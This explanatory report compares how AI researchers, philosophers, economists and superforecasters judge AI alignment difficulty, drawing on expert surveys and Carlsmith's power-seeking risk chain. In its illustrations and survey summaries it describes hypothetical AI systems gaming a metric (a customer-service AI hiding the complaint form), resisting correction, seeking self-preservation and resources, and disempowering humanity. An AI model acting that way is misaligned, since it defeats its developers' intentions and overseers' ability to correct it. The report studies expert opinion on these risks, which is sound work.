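# Do academic disciplines differ in how hard they judge AI alignment to be?

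## What alignment difficulty, risk and discipline mean here

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. People who study AI disagree about how hard this will be in highly capable systems. A common explanation is that computer scientists, economists, philosophers and biologists each hold a typical view of the problem because of what their fields taught them to notice. Few studies have asked people directly how hard alignment is, so most of the evidence on this explanation consists of estimates of how likely an AI disaster is. Those estimates differ less between the academic fields that researchers have compared so far than between communities, such as AI safety researchers and other AI researchers, or between people who had and had not already thought much about the subject.

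Opinion within a single field can range from one extreme to the other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Two people can't show what the average computer scientist thinks, but their disagreement makes it unlikely that training in a field determines someone's estimate.

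### Alignment and its difficulty

Suppose a hotel chain puts an AI system in charge of customer service and tells it to reduce the number of complaints. The system could help fix the problems guests complain about, but it could also make the complaint form hard to find, which would reduce complaints without giving the managers what they wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes this as a general problem with advanced AI, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) gave AI researchers a summary of Russell's argument and asked how hard the problem was compared with other problems in AI. Theirs is one of the few surveys with a direct question about difficulty.

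A hotel manager would probably notice the missing form within a week and change the instruction. The worry about highly capable systems is that nobody might notice the problem in time, or that the system might resist correction.

Below, "alignment" means getting an AI system to do what its developer or user intends. Field defines it more broadly, as the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests. A system that helps its user defraud a pensioner is aligned in the narrow sense but misaligned in the broad one. Survey respondents may well have had the broad sense in mind.

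Alignment difficulty is how much time, effort and new insight it takes to align highly capable AI systems. Judging difficulty is different from predicting whether developers will succeed. Someone can think alignment is very hard but expect developers to manage it because many able people will work on it for decades, or think it is fairly easy but expect failure because companies in a hurry will skip the work. The second worry is common. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks, and competition between developers tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

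### Why a risk estimate does not measure difficulty

A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a defined harm by a stated date. For harm that comes about through misalignment, it breaks down into a product:

Risk = P(arrival) × P(misalignment, given arrival) × P(disaster, given misalignment)

Arrival means that highly capable AI exists by the date in question. Misalignment means that such a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, and disaster means that this misalignment leads to the harm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith splits the same chain into more premises. Only misalignment has much to do with difficulty, and a person's estimate of it also depends on how much effort they expect developers to make.

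Here are three imaginary people who answer the same question about risk.

| | Arrival | Misalignment, given arrival | Disaster, given misalignment | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 30% | 50% | 13.5% |
| Ben | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3% |
| Carla | 30% | 90% | 50% | 13.5% |

Ana and Ben agree about alignment, but Ana's risk estimate is four and a half times Ben's because she thinks highly capable AI is more likely to arrive. Carla thinks misalignment is three times as likely as Ana does, yet their risk estimates are the same. A researcher who collected only the risk estimates in the last column would group Ana with Carla, even though Ana and Ben are the two who agree about alignment.

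Real survey data show something close to the case of Ana and Ben. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert and public predictions, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030, and it reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%. So two groups that agreed on the risk in each scenario could still give answers that differ by a factor of five, if one was sure of slow progress and the other was sure of rapid progress.

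The panel's written reasons also show a weakness in the formula. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. How soon AI arrives therefore affects the other two factors, and a person who expects it soon may think misalignment more likely for that reason alone.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by telling respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, then asking how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. Grace and colleagues did the same in their 2023 survey, where the median respondent gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. These answers are closer to a measure of alignment difficulty, but they still combine how likely misalignment is with how likely it is to lead to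 disaster. They also include harms that don't involve misalignment, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI system to design a virus. The two surveys also described different machines. Müller and Bostrom asked about one that matches an ordinary person in most professions, while Grace and colleagues asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

How harm is defined matters as much as the conditions. The economist Ezra Karger helped to run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he explains that the organisers asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population, roughly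 800 million people, within five years. In these forecasting studies, extinction means that the population falls below 5,000. Saeri and colleagues use a far lower threshold for catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

With the lower bar, their experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% to a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030, assuming business as usual. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 1% by 2030, even assuming rapid progress. The gap between these figures doesn't show how much more worried one panel was than the other, because the panels answered different questions and a few very high estimates usually pull a mean above the median.

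### Four things that studies call a field

In this report, a discipline is a person's field of academic training. Surveys seldom record this. They may instead define someone's field by the subject of their degree, their department, the type of organisation that employs them, or the topic they currently work on. For many people these coincide, but AI also attracts people from other fields. For example, a woman with a doctorate in philosophy might hold a part-time post in a computer science department, earn most of her income at an AI company and do research on alignment. Her answer could count towards the average for philosophers, computer scientists, industry professionals or safety researchers, depending on whether the survey records degree, department, employer or topic.

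The main surveys have made different choices here:

- Müller and Bostrom did ask respondents for their main academic discipline. Of 170 people, 107 named computer science and 20 philosophy. But they broke down the results by where they had recruited people: a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, a pair of conferences on artificial general intelligence, a Greek professional association, and a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.
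- Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, recruited computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff. They then re-sorted everyone who enrolled by current main affiliation, so that a computer scientist whom they found through a well-cited paper, but who now works at an AI company, moved to the industry group.
- Field asked 111 people what they were currently working on, and offered academic research, industry and AI safety as the main answers.
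- Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published in six leading AI venues, whatever their degree. They compared academia with industry and one region of undergraduate study with another.

These choices affect what we can conclude from the results. Field's respondents rated how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Academics averaged 3.27, industry professionals 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57. The gap between these communities is large, but there were only about ten safety researchers, and most of them came through a single fellowship. The gap is also not evidence about disciplines, because a safety researcher may have a computer science degree like everyone else in the sample.

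### Experts, superforecasters and medians

A domain expert is someone a study's organisers recruited for knowledge of a particular risk or technology. In the 2022 tournament, the domains included AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The label doesn't specify what someone trained in or how much they know about neighbouring subjects. Pandemic specialists and AI engineers, for example, may know little about each other's fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, records the participants' view that meaningful estimates depend on people with both deep domain knowledge and enough background in AI development, and that such people are especially rare.

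Superforecasters are generalists from any discipline who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Murphy and colleagues explain that most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in some year of a geopolitical forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency. The most quoted gap in the literature is therefore between people chosen for subject knowledge and people chosen for their forecasting record, not between disciplines. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Their accuracy so far gives little reason to favour either group, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that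 the two did about equally well on 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025.

Most of these figures are medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and extreme answers hardly move it. If nine people put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, on a form that accepted any year up to 5000, and got a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. A group's median risk estimate need not equal the product of its median estimates for arrival, misalignment and disaster, so nobody can work backwards from a published median to what the group thinks about alignment.

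A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joined them or who answered a survey, not from what the whole group believes. If worried computer scientists answer a survey and unworried ones ignore it, computer scientists as a group will look more worried than they are.

### What a clean test needs

To compare how hard disciplines judge alignment to be, a researcher would first have to ask people from each field the same question in the same words, because small changes in wording can change the answers. Ideally, the question would be about difficulty itself. If not, the researcher should at least tell everyone to assume that highly capable AI has arrived.

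The samples also have to be comparable, so researchers should recruit people from each field by the same rule. Philosophers found at a conference on AI risk, for example, have already shown an interest in the subject, while economists found through a list of citations may not have. Researchers should also record the field of each person's degrees and check who declined to answer.

When the question is about risk, comparisons between fields need to control separately for expected AI progress, as the example of Ana and Ben shows. Researchers can do this by asking each person how soon they expect highly capable AI, then comparing people from different fields who give similar dates.

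The last control is for prior engagement, meaning how much someone had read or thought about the subject before the survey. Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome among both academic and industry researchers. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had thought about it little. To explain a similar pattern elsewhere in their survey, they suggest that thinking about the subject may improve people's judgment, or that people who are already worried may think about it more, which would be a selection effect. Controlling for engagement can also remove part of a degree's effect. This would happen if a philosophy degree made people more likely to read about alignment and the reading changed their minds. It would be sensible to report the gap between fields both with and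 without the control.

Murphy and colleagues' panel comes closest to this design. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff answer the same questions, and the differences between the groups are small and rarely statistically significant. But the panel groups people by current affiliation, and its first three rounds covered AI progress, AI in science and AI adoption, which concern the arrival of advanced AI much more than alignment.

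## Direct questions about how hard alignment is

More than a thousand AI researchers have answered a survey question about how hard alignment is, and most said it is harder than other problems in AI. Outside AI research, the closest evidence comes from a few dozen people, including philosophers and superforecasters, who reviewed an argument about AI risk premise by premise. They are too few to represent their fields, but their answers show that people can think alignment is hard and still expect little danger from AI.

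### AI researchers on Russell's problem

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Some respondents in each survey read a short passage by Stuart Russell, which appears in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Russell starts by claiming that the measure an AI system tries to maximise may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. He also claims that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

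Russell then explains why a small mismatch could do a lot of harm. Suppose a system controls *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. Nothing in the objective keeps the others at sensible values, so the system will often push them to extremes. For instance, the hotel chain's AI system might control prices, heating and staff breaks, while its score depends only on complaints and costs. If shorter breaks save a little money, the system will cut breaks to zero, because the score gives them no value.

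After the passage, respondents answered three questions: whether the argument points at an important problem and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it is to work on this problem today and how hard the problem is. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 answers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) report the later ones.

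| How hard is this problem? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much easier than other problems in AI | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| As hard | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| *People who took the survey* | *352* | *738* | *2,778* |

Each person saw only a random selection of the questions, so fewer people answered this one than took the survey. In 2023, 1,274 people answered it. AI Impacts did not publish the number for the earlier years alongside the results, but Grace and colleagues report that 167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022 answered a similar question, about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. If about as many answered the difficulty question, the margin of error would be roughly seven percentage points in 2016 and six in 2022. The share who said "harder" or "much harder" rose from 33% to 57%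 between those years, too large a rise to be due to chance. It was 57% again in 2023, although a smaller share chose "much harder".

The rise could reflect newcomers to the field with different views, rather than researchers changing their minds. In 2016 AI Impacts wrote to 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences. In 2022 it wrote to about 4,300, a random half of the eligible authors from the same two conferences, so most of them can't have been in the earlier group.

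The answers may also have changed because the AI problems that respondents compared alignment with became easier. In all three surveys, most respondents said that progress in their own area of AI had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first. A researcher who correctly called alignment "as hard" in 2016 could then be right to call it "harder" in 2022, even if alignment itself had stayed the same.

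Researchers were much less sure that alignment should take priority over other work. In 2023, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, 30% thought it less valuable, and the rest saw no difference. In 2016, 63% had thought it less valuable. A researcher can consistently think that a problem is important and hard but that it is too early to work on it, for example if they think nobody can do useful work on aligning highly capable systems until such systems exist.

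### What the Russell question leaves open

The answers compare alignment with other problems in AI, so they don't measure how hard anyone thinks alignment is on its own. Imagine two more researchers, Dev and Elsa. Dev expects the field to solve most problems in AI within ten years and alignment within fifteen, so he answers "harder". Elsa expects both to take a century, so she answers "as hard". Dev expects a solution to alignment 85 years before Elsa does, but his answer looks more pessimistic in the table.

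It is also unclear which problem people had in mind. Russell's passage covers both badly specified objectives and the pursuit of resources, and AI researchers seem to find the first more plausible. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what at least some leading AI systems would be like in 2043, and about 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. But in Grace and colleagues' comparison of the eleven traits on the list, only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. These traits match Russell's claims only loosely, since an unexpected solution can be a good one. Still, many who called the problem hard may have been thinking about how to specify what we want rather than how to stop a system from seizing power.

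Russell's passage also refers to the values of the human race, which is alignment in the broad sense. Someone who thinks alignment in the narrow sense is easy could therefore still answer "much harder".

Answers are easier to interpret when a question asks how likely one part of the problem is to be solved by a given date, rather than whether alignment in general is "harder". In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Knowing those reasons would help with alignment because developers could check whether a system was pursuing the right goal. Of the 912 researchers who answered, 61% put the chance below 40%, and 26% put it below 10%.

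AI Impacts invited only AI researchers, which is the biggest limit on using its surveys to compare disciplines. Some of the 2016 respondents worked in statistics, neuroscience or theoretical computer science, but most were in machine learning, and the published results don't break down the difficulty answers by field. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and it has released the anonymised responses, so someone could at least compare areas within AI.

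The answers are also getting old. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran another in 2024, with results "coming soon". Grace and colleagues' October 2025 article covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI systems have solved many problems that were open in 2023, so "compared to other problems in AI" would mean something different to a respondent today.

### Carlsmith's estimate of difficulty

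In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith split the risk into six premises and gave each a probability. Carlsmith is a philosopher who was then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The premises concern AI systems that are highly capable, can make and carry out plans, and understand their situation well enough to see how power would help them. If all six are true by 2070, the result is an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential.

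Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to a premise that comes close to a direct statement about difficulty. The premise is that building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. The philosopher David Thorstad labels this premise "Alignment Difficulty" in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

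This number is Carlsmith's probability that alignment passes a certain threshold of difficulty, not his estimate of how hard alignment is. The threshold is relative, as in the Russell question, but here the comparison is with building a misaligned system that people would want to use. Someone could reject the premise because they think alignment is easy, or because they expect misaligned systems to misbehave so obviously that no company would deploy them, however hard it is to build an aligned one.

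Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. The table shows their median answers from May 2023 next to Carlsmith's original figures. Each figure is the probability of a premise if the ones above it are true, so we can multiply the figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Super-forecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
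| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| **Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones** | **40%** | **20.8%** | **58%** | **41.8%** |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This leads to the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

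Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%. According to a summary of the report, *power seeking ai and existential risk*, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% a year later. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, a gap that can arise when medians are multiplied.

The superforecasters thought alignment was more likely to be hard than Carlsmith did, and were more confident that the systems in question would arrive. The product of their probabilities for the first three premises was twice Carlsmith's. Their final risk estimate was still much lower, because they doubted that misaligned systems would do great damage, and doubted even more that the damage would grow into a loss of human control.

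Swapping single answers shows how much the difficulty premise matters. Using the superforecasters' 58% for difficulty would have raised Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 7.4%, while using their 5% for disempowerment instead would have lowered it to 0.6%. Someone who saw only the final estimates, 5% from Carlsmith and 1% from the superforecasters, would probably guess wrongly that Carlsmith thought alignment was harder.

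### Does a chain of premises make the risk look too small?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, also reviewed the report and objected to its format. Splitting a disaster into many steps that all have to happen can produce a low overall probability even if each step looks likely. Six steps at 80% each give a 26% chance of disaster. Soares thought it more natural to ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. If six things have to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, had a similar complaint.

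The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show which list of steps is right. That depends on whether disaster requires all of Carlsmith's conditions or happens by default unless people prevent it. People who think alignment is very hard tend to see disaster as the default, so their view of difficulty also affects how they set up the problem.

The superforecasters' answer to another question gives Soares some support. Good Judgment also asked them a single question about existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they gave it a 6% chance by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Their answers on the six premises imply a little over 1%, assuming Carlsmith's systems arrive by 2070. Some of the difference must come from the later deadline, which leaves another 130 years for something to go wrong. The two questions also describe different technology, since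 the forecasters gave Carlsmith's systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 but AGI only 40%. So we can't tell from this comparison how much the chain of premises lowered their answers.

### Who reviewed the report

Open Philanthropy asked people from several fields to review a draft, and twelve agreed to publish their comments. Four of the twelve are academic philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. An academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team published their comments anonymously. Most of the others worked on AI safety, AI governance or forecasting. An academic economist who focuses on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

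The table sets three estimates of difficulty beside the final risk.

| Reviewer | Training | Alignment is hard, in roughly Carlsmith's sense | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith (original figures) | Philosophy | 40% | 5% |
| Nate Soares | Computer science and economics | 95% | More than 77% |
| 21 superforecasters (median) | Mixed | 58% | 1% |

Soares's 95% is not quite comparable with the other two figures because it assumes only that the systems arrive, while the others also assume strong incentives to build them. Soares's estimate then has only one more step, a 95% chance that misaligned systems lead to catastrophe once people have deployed them. Multiplying these two figures by the 85% chance that the systems arrive in time gives about a 77% chance of catastrophe.

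The superforecasters come second on difficulty and last on risk, so the order of the three differs between the columns.

We can't infer anything about the average philosopher or computer scientist from so few answers. If exactly half of all philosophers would call the difficulty premise more likely than not, there would still be a one in eight chance that four picked at random all gave the same answer. Open Philanthropy also did not pick its reviewers at random, since it wanted people who were willing to read a long report on AI risk and could say something useful about it.

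### One reviewer's case for low risk

In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had studied economics, accepted that alignment may be hard but thought disaster was much less likely than Carlsmith did. Aschenbrenner mainly argued that competition already keeps powerful agents in check, including large companies and hostile states whose interests differ from everyone else's. A misaligned AI system would likewise appear in a world with many other capable AI systems, which people could use to defend against it.

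Carlsmith replied that AI systems could hold one another in check while people lost the ability to compete with any of them. He compared this to the position of chimpanzees, which have lost control of their future to humans as a group, even though humans compete with one another and no single human has taken over the world.

They also disagreed about whether many systems would fail at once. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that separate AI systems, some of them built by rival militaries, would all be misaligned in a similar way. Carlsmith argued that if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one, and that the systems wouldn't have to cooperate with each other to be dangerous.

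Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagreed about what counts as alignment. Aschenbrenner thought it would not be very hard to tell one AI system to fight another, for example by defending a network against the other's attacks. Carlsmith answered that getting a misaligned system to fight on your side, in a way you would be happy with, is nearly the same task as aligning it in practice. If Carlsmith is right, Aschenbrenner's optimism about defence is partly optimism about alignment, recorded under a different premise. The superforecasters' low figure for disempowerment could also partly reflect optimism about alignment. A reviewer's answer to the difficulty premise may therefore understate how much of the problem they think people can solve.

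One review can't show whether Aschenbrenner's training in economics led him to the argument about competition or whether the argument appeals to many people who doubt that AI will cause a disaster. The superforecasters, who came from many fields, also thought that disempowerment was unlikely.

### Other fields

Neither the AI Impacts surveys nor the reviews of Carlsmith's report include security researchers, psychologists or lawyers as a group, so they give no estimate of how hard these professions think alignment is. Only a handful of philosophers reviewed the report, and the one academic economist who reviewed it kept their review private.

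Müller and Bostrom surveyed some philosophers, and Murphy and colleagues' panel includes economists, but the questions in both studies were mainly about the arrival and effects of advanced AI.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came from a range of fields. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, summarised their teams' written arguments about alignment. Those who expected advanced AI to be aligned said that the field of AI safety was growing and that AI systems could help with the research. Those who expected it to be misaligned said that safety work was advancing more slowly than AI itself, that investment might be too low, and that developers might get only a few attempts. Almost all of these arguments are about how much effort people will make and how much time they will have, rather than how hard the problem is in itself, so even a forecast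 of misalignment from these teams would have been a poor measure of difficulty.

Comparisons between fields on one question may not carry over to another. Grace and colleagues compared the machine learning researchers they surveyed in 2016 with the AI and robotics experts Toby Walsh surveyed in 2017. The median dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence were 2057 for machine learning researchers, 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Grace and colleagues concluded that the groups roughly agreed about timing, but warned that they might differ on other topics.

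Researchers who want to survey other fields would also need a better question. A lawyer or a psychologist can't easily say whether alignment is harder than other problems in AI without knowing how hard those problems are. Carlsmith's premise avoids that comparison, but respondents would still have to judge how difficult it is to build two kinds of AI system. Researchers might do better to describe a particular system and ask how likely a team of a given size would be to align it within ten years. Everyone would then judge the same task with the same resources, so their answers would depend less on how much effort they expect developers to make.

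## Theorists, engineers and subfields of AI

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, asked four groups of people interested in AI how human-level machines would turn out for humanity. The two groups they called theoretical put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 22% on average, and the two they called technical put it at about 7%. At least 95 of the 115 answers from the theoretical groups came from people who weren't philosophers, and the published results don't show what the philosophers thought, so we can't conclude from this gap that philosophers worry about AI more than engineers do. Later surveys allow some comparisons within AI research, where the differences are mostly small.

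### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 answers. They recruited from four places:

- The Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, which took place in Thessaloniki in 2011. Most people there were interested in theory and did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy.
- Two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford in December 2012. People there thought that AI research should return to the goal of building general intelligence, and the vast majority did technical work.
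- The Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published AI researchers.
- The 100 living AI authors with the most citations. They mostly did technical work and were older than the average academic.

Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, assuming it would exist. The table gives the mean for each effect, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

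| Group | Answers | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | **18%** |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | **24%** |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | **6%** |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | **8%** |

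The 22% average combines the top two rows and the 7% average combines the bottom two, with each group weighted by its number of answers. The form described the worst outcome as "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and did not define it further.

### Were the worried groups philosophers?

Müller and Bostrom noted the difference between the theoretical and technical groups but did not try to explain it. The word "theoretical" suits the Thessaloniki conference but not the AGI conferences, where by their own account nearly everyone did technical work. If we instead sort the groups by whether most of their members did technical work, the gap between theorists and engineers almost disappears. The one group that mostly did not gave a mean of 18%, and the three that mostly did gave a combined mean of 17%.

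The respondents included 107 computer scientists, 20 philosophers, 14 people from psychology or cognitive science, and 10 from mathematics or physics. The other 19 named another field or none. The paper doesn't break down the forecasts by discipline, and the results page on the PT-AI conference website refers readers to the paper. The paper also doesn't use respondents' ratings of their own technical expertise, which would have been a more direct way to compare theorists with engineers.

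In the two groups with high estimates, computer scientists outnumbered philosophers by at least 52 to 20. The other two groups, the Greek association and the most-cited authors, gave 55 answers between them. Even if all 55 came from computer scientists, the remaining 52 computer scientists must have been in the groups with high estimates.

Suppose the philosophers produced the whole gap, with all 20 in the two high groups and everyone else in those groups giving the same 7% as the engineers. The philosophers would then have had to put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 92% to pull the average up to 22%. That is hard to believe, so many of the worried people must have come from other fields.

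The philosophers may still have been more worried than the other people at the conference. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes the speakers in Thessaloniki as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others, so many of the 20 philosophers probably answered as members of that group. The published figures are compatible with an average of 18% among the philosophers, if they answered like everyone else at the conference, or about 31%, if all 20 answered as part of that group and its other 23 members gave 7%.

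### What else set the groups apart

Müller organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom organised one of the Oxford conferences and hosted the other. People in the two high groups therefore knew who was asking, and more of them replied. Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them. People who travel to a conference on general AI probably also expect the technology to matter a great deal, whatever they studied.

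The people at the AGI conferences also expected events to move faster. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, compared with 55% in the Greek association and 50% among the most-cited authors. Even among people who agree on how hard alignment is, those who expect machines to go far beyond human ability will see both very good and very bad outcomes as more likely. This fits the answers of the AGI group, who put 52% on the two extreme outcomes, more than any other group.

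That explanation doesn't work for the Thessaloniki group. Its median for the same question was 60%, fairly close to the engineers' figures, and its median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2048, against 2050 in both technical groups. The Thessaloniki group was simply more pessimistic about the results, putting 41% on the two good outcomes, compared with about 60% in the technical groups. The two theoretical groups therefore reached similar estimates of catastrophe despite quite different expectations about the future.

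The AGI group and the most-cited authors may also have had different machines in mind. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and 46% of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in software. None of the most-cited authors did. An emulated brain might start out with human values, so aligning one could be a different problem from aligning a system built from scratch.

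The small samples are another reason for caution, because these figures are means and a few very high estimates could account for much of the difference. For example, if five of the 43 people in the Thessaloniki group answered 90%, the other 38 would need to average only 8.5% to give the published 18%, and most of the group would have agreed with the most-cited authors.

### Surveys of different parts of AI

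Computer scientists disagreed about AI risk long before 2012. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, conducted in the early 1970s. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming.

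Grace and colleagues summarise three more recent surveys that cover different parts of computer science. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two machine learning conferences that AI Impacts used for its 2016 and 2022 surveys. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In the last week of October 2023, just after AI Impacts closed that year's survey, a polling firm questioned computer science professors for Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey*.

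| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two machine learning conferences | Probability that advanced AI is extremely bad for humanity | Median 5% |
| 2019 | 524 authors from the same two conferences | Nearly the same | Median 2% |
| 2022 | 559 authors from the same two conferences | Same as 2016 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2022 | 327 language-processing researchers | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
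| October 2023 | 2,704 authors from six AI venues | Same as 2016 | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| October 2023 | 216 computer science professors | How optimistic are you about where we will end up with AI? | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |

The drop to 2% in 2019 has nothing to do with subfields, because each survey sampled authors from the same two conferences. It seems more likely that the surveys differed in some way that affected the answers than that machine learning researchers became less worried after 2016 and then more worried again by 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues' question was similar to its own but not identical. If two surveys of the same conferences can differ by three percentage points, a gap of that size between two subfields is weak evidence of a real difference when different teams have measured them.

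The language-processing researchers are even harder to compare with other groups, because they only had to agree or disagree that a catastrophe was plausible, and people may differ on how likely something must be to count as plausible. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 58% gave at least 5%. If language-processing researchers call anything above 10% plausible, the 36% who agreed are close to the 38% in that survey. If their threshold is 5%, they look less worried than its respondents. Their question also included catastrophes less severe than extinction, which should have made it easier to agree.

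AI Impacts' respondents would look about as relaxed as the professors if they had answered only a question about optimism. In 2023, 68% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, close to the professors' 72%. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A professor who feels "somewhat optimistic" could easily hold the same view.

### Venue, seniority and region

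Comparing subfields is fairer within a single survey, where everyone answers the same questions. AI Impacts' 2023 survey added four venues to NeurIPS and ICML, which widened the range of AI specialties it covered. Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at the original two conferences with people who had published only at the new venues. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence were about three months apart. For most individual tasks and jobs, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the gap was also less than a year.

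The largest gap was about six years, for the date by which machines could do every human job, which is small compared with the 93 years that respondents as a whole expected this to take. All these comparisons are about when AI will be able to do something. Grace and colleagues did not publish a comparison of risk estimates by venue or by the area of AI in which people had worked longest.

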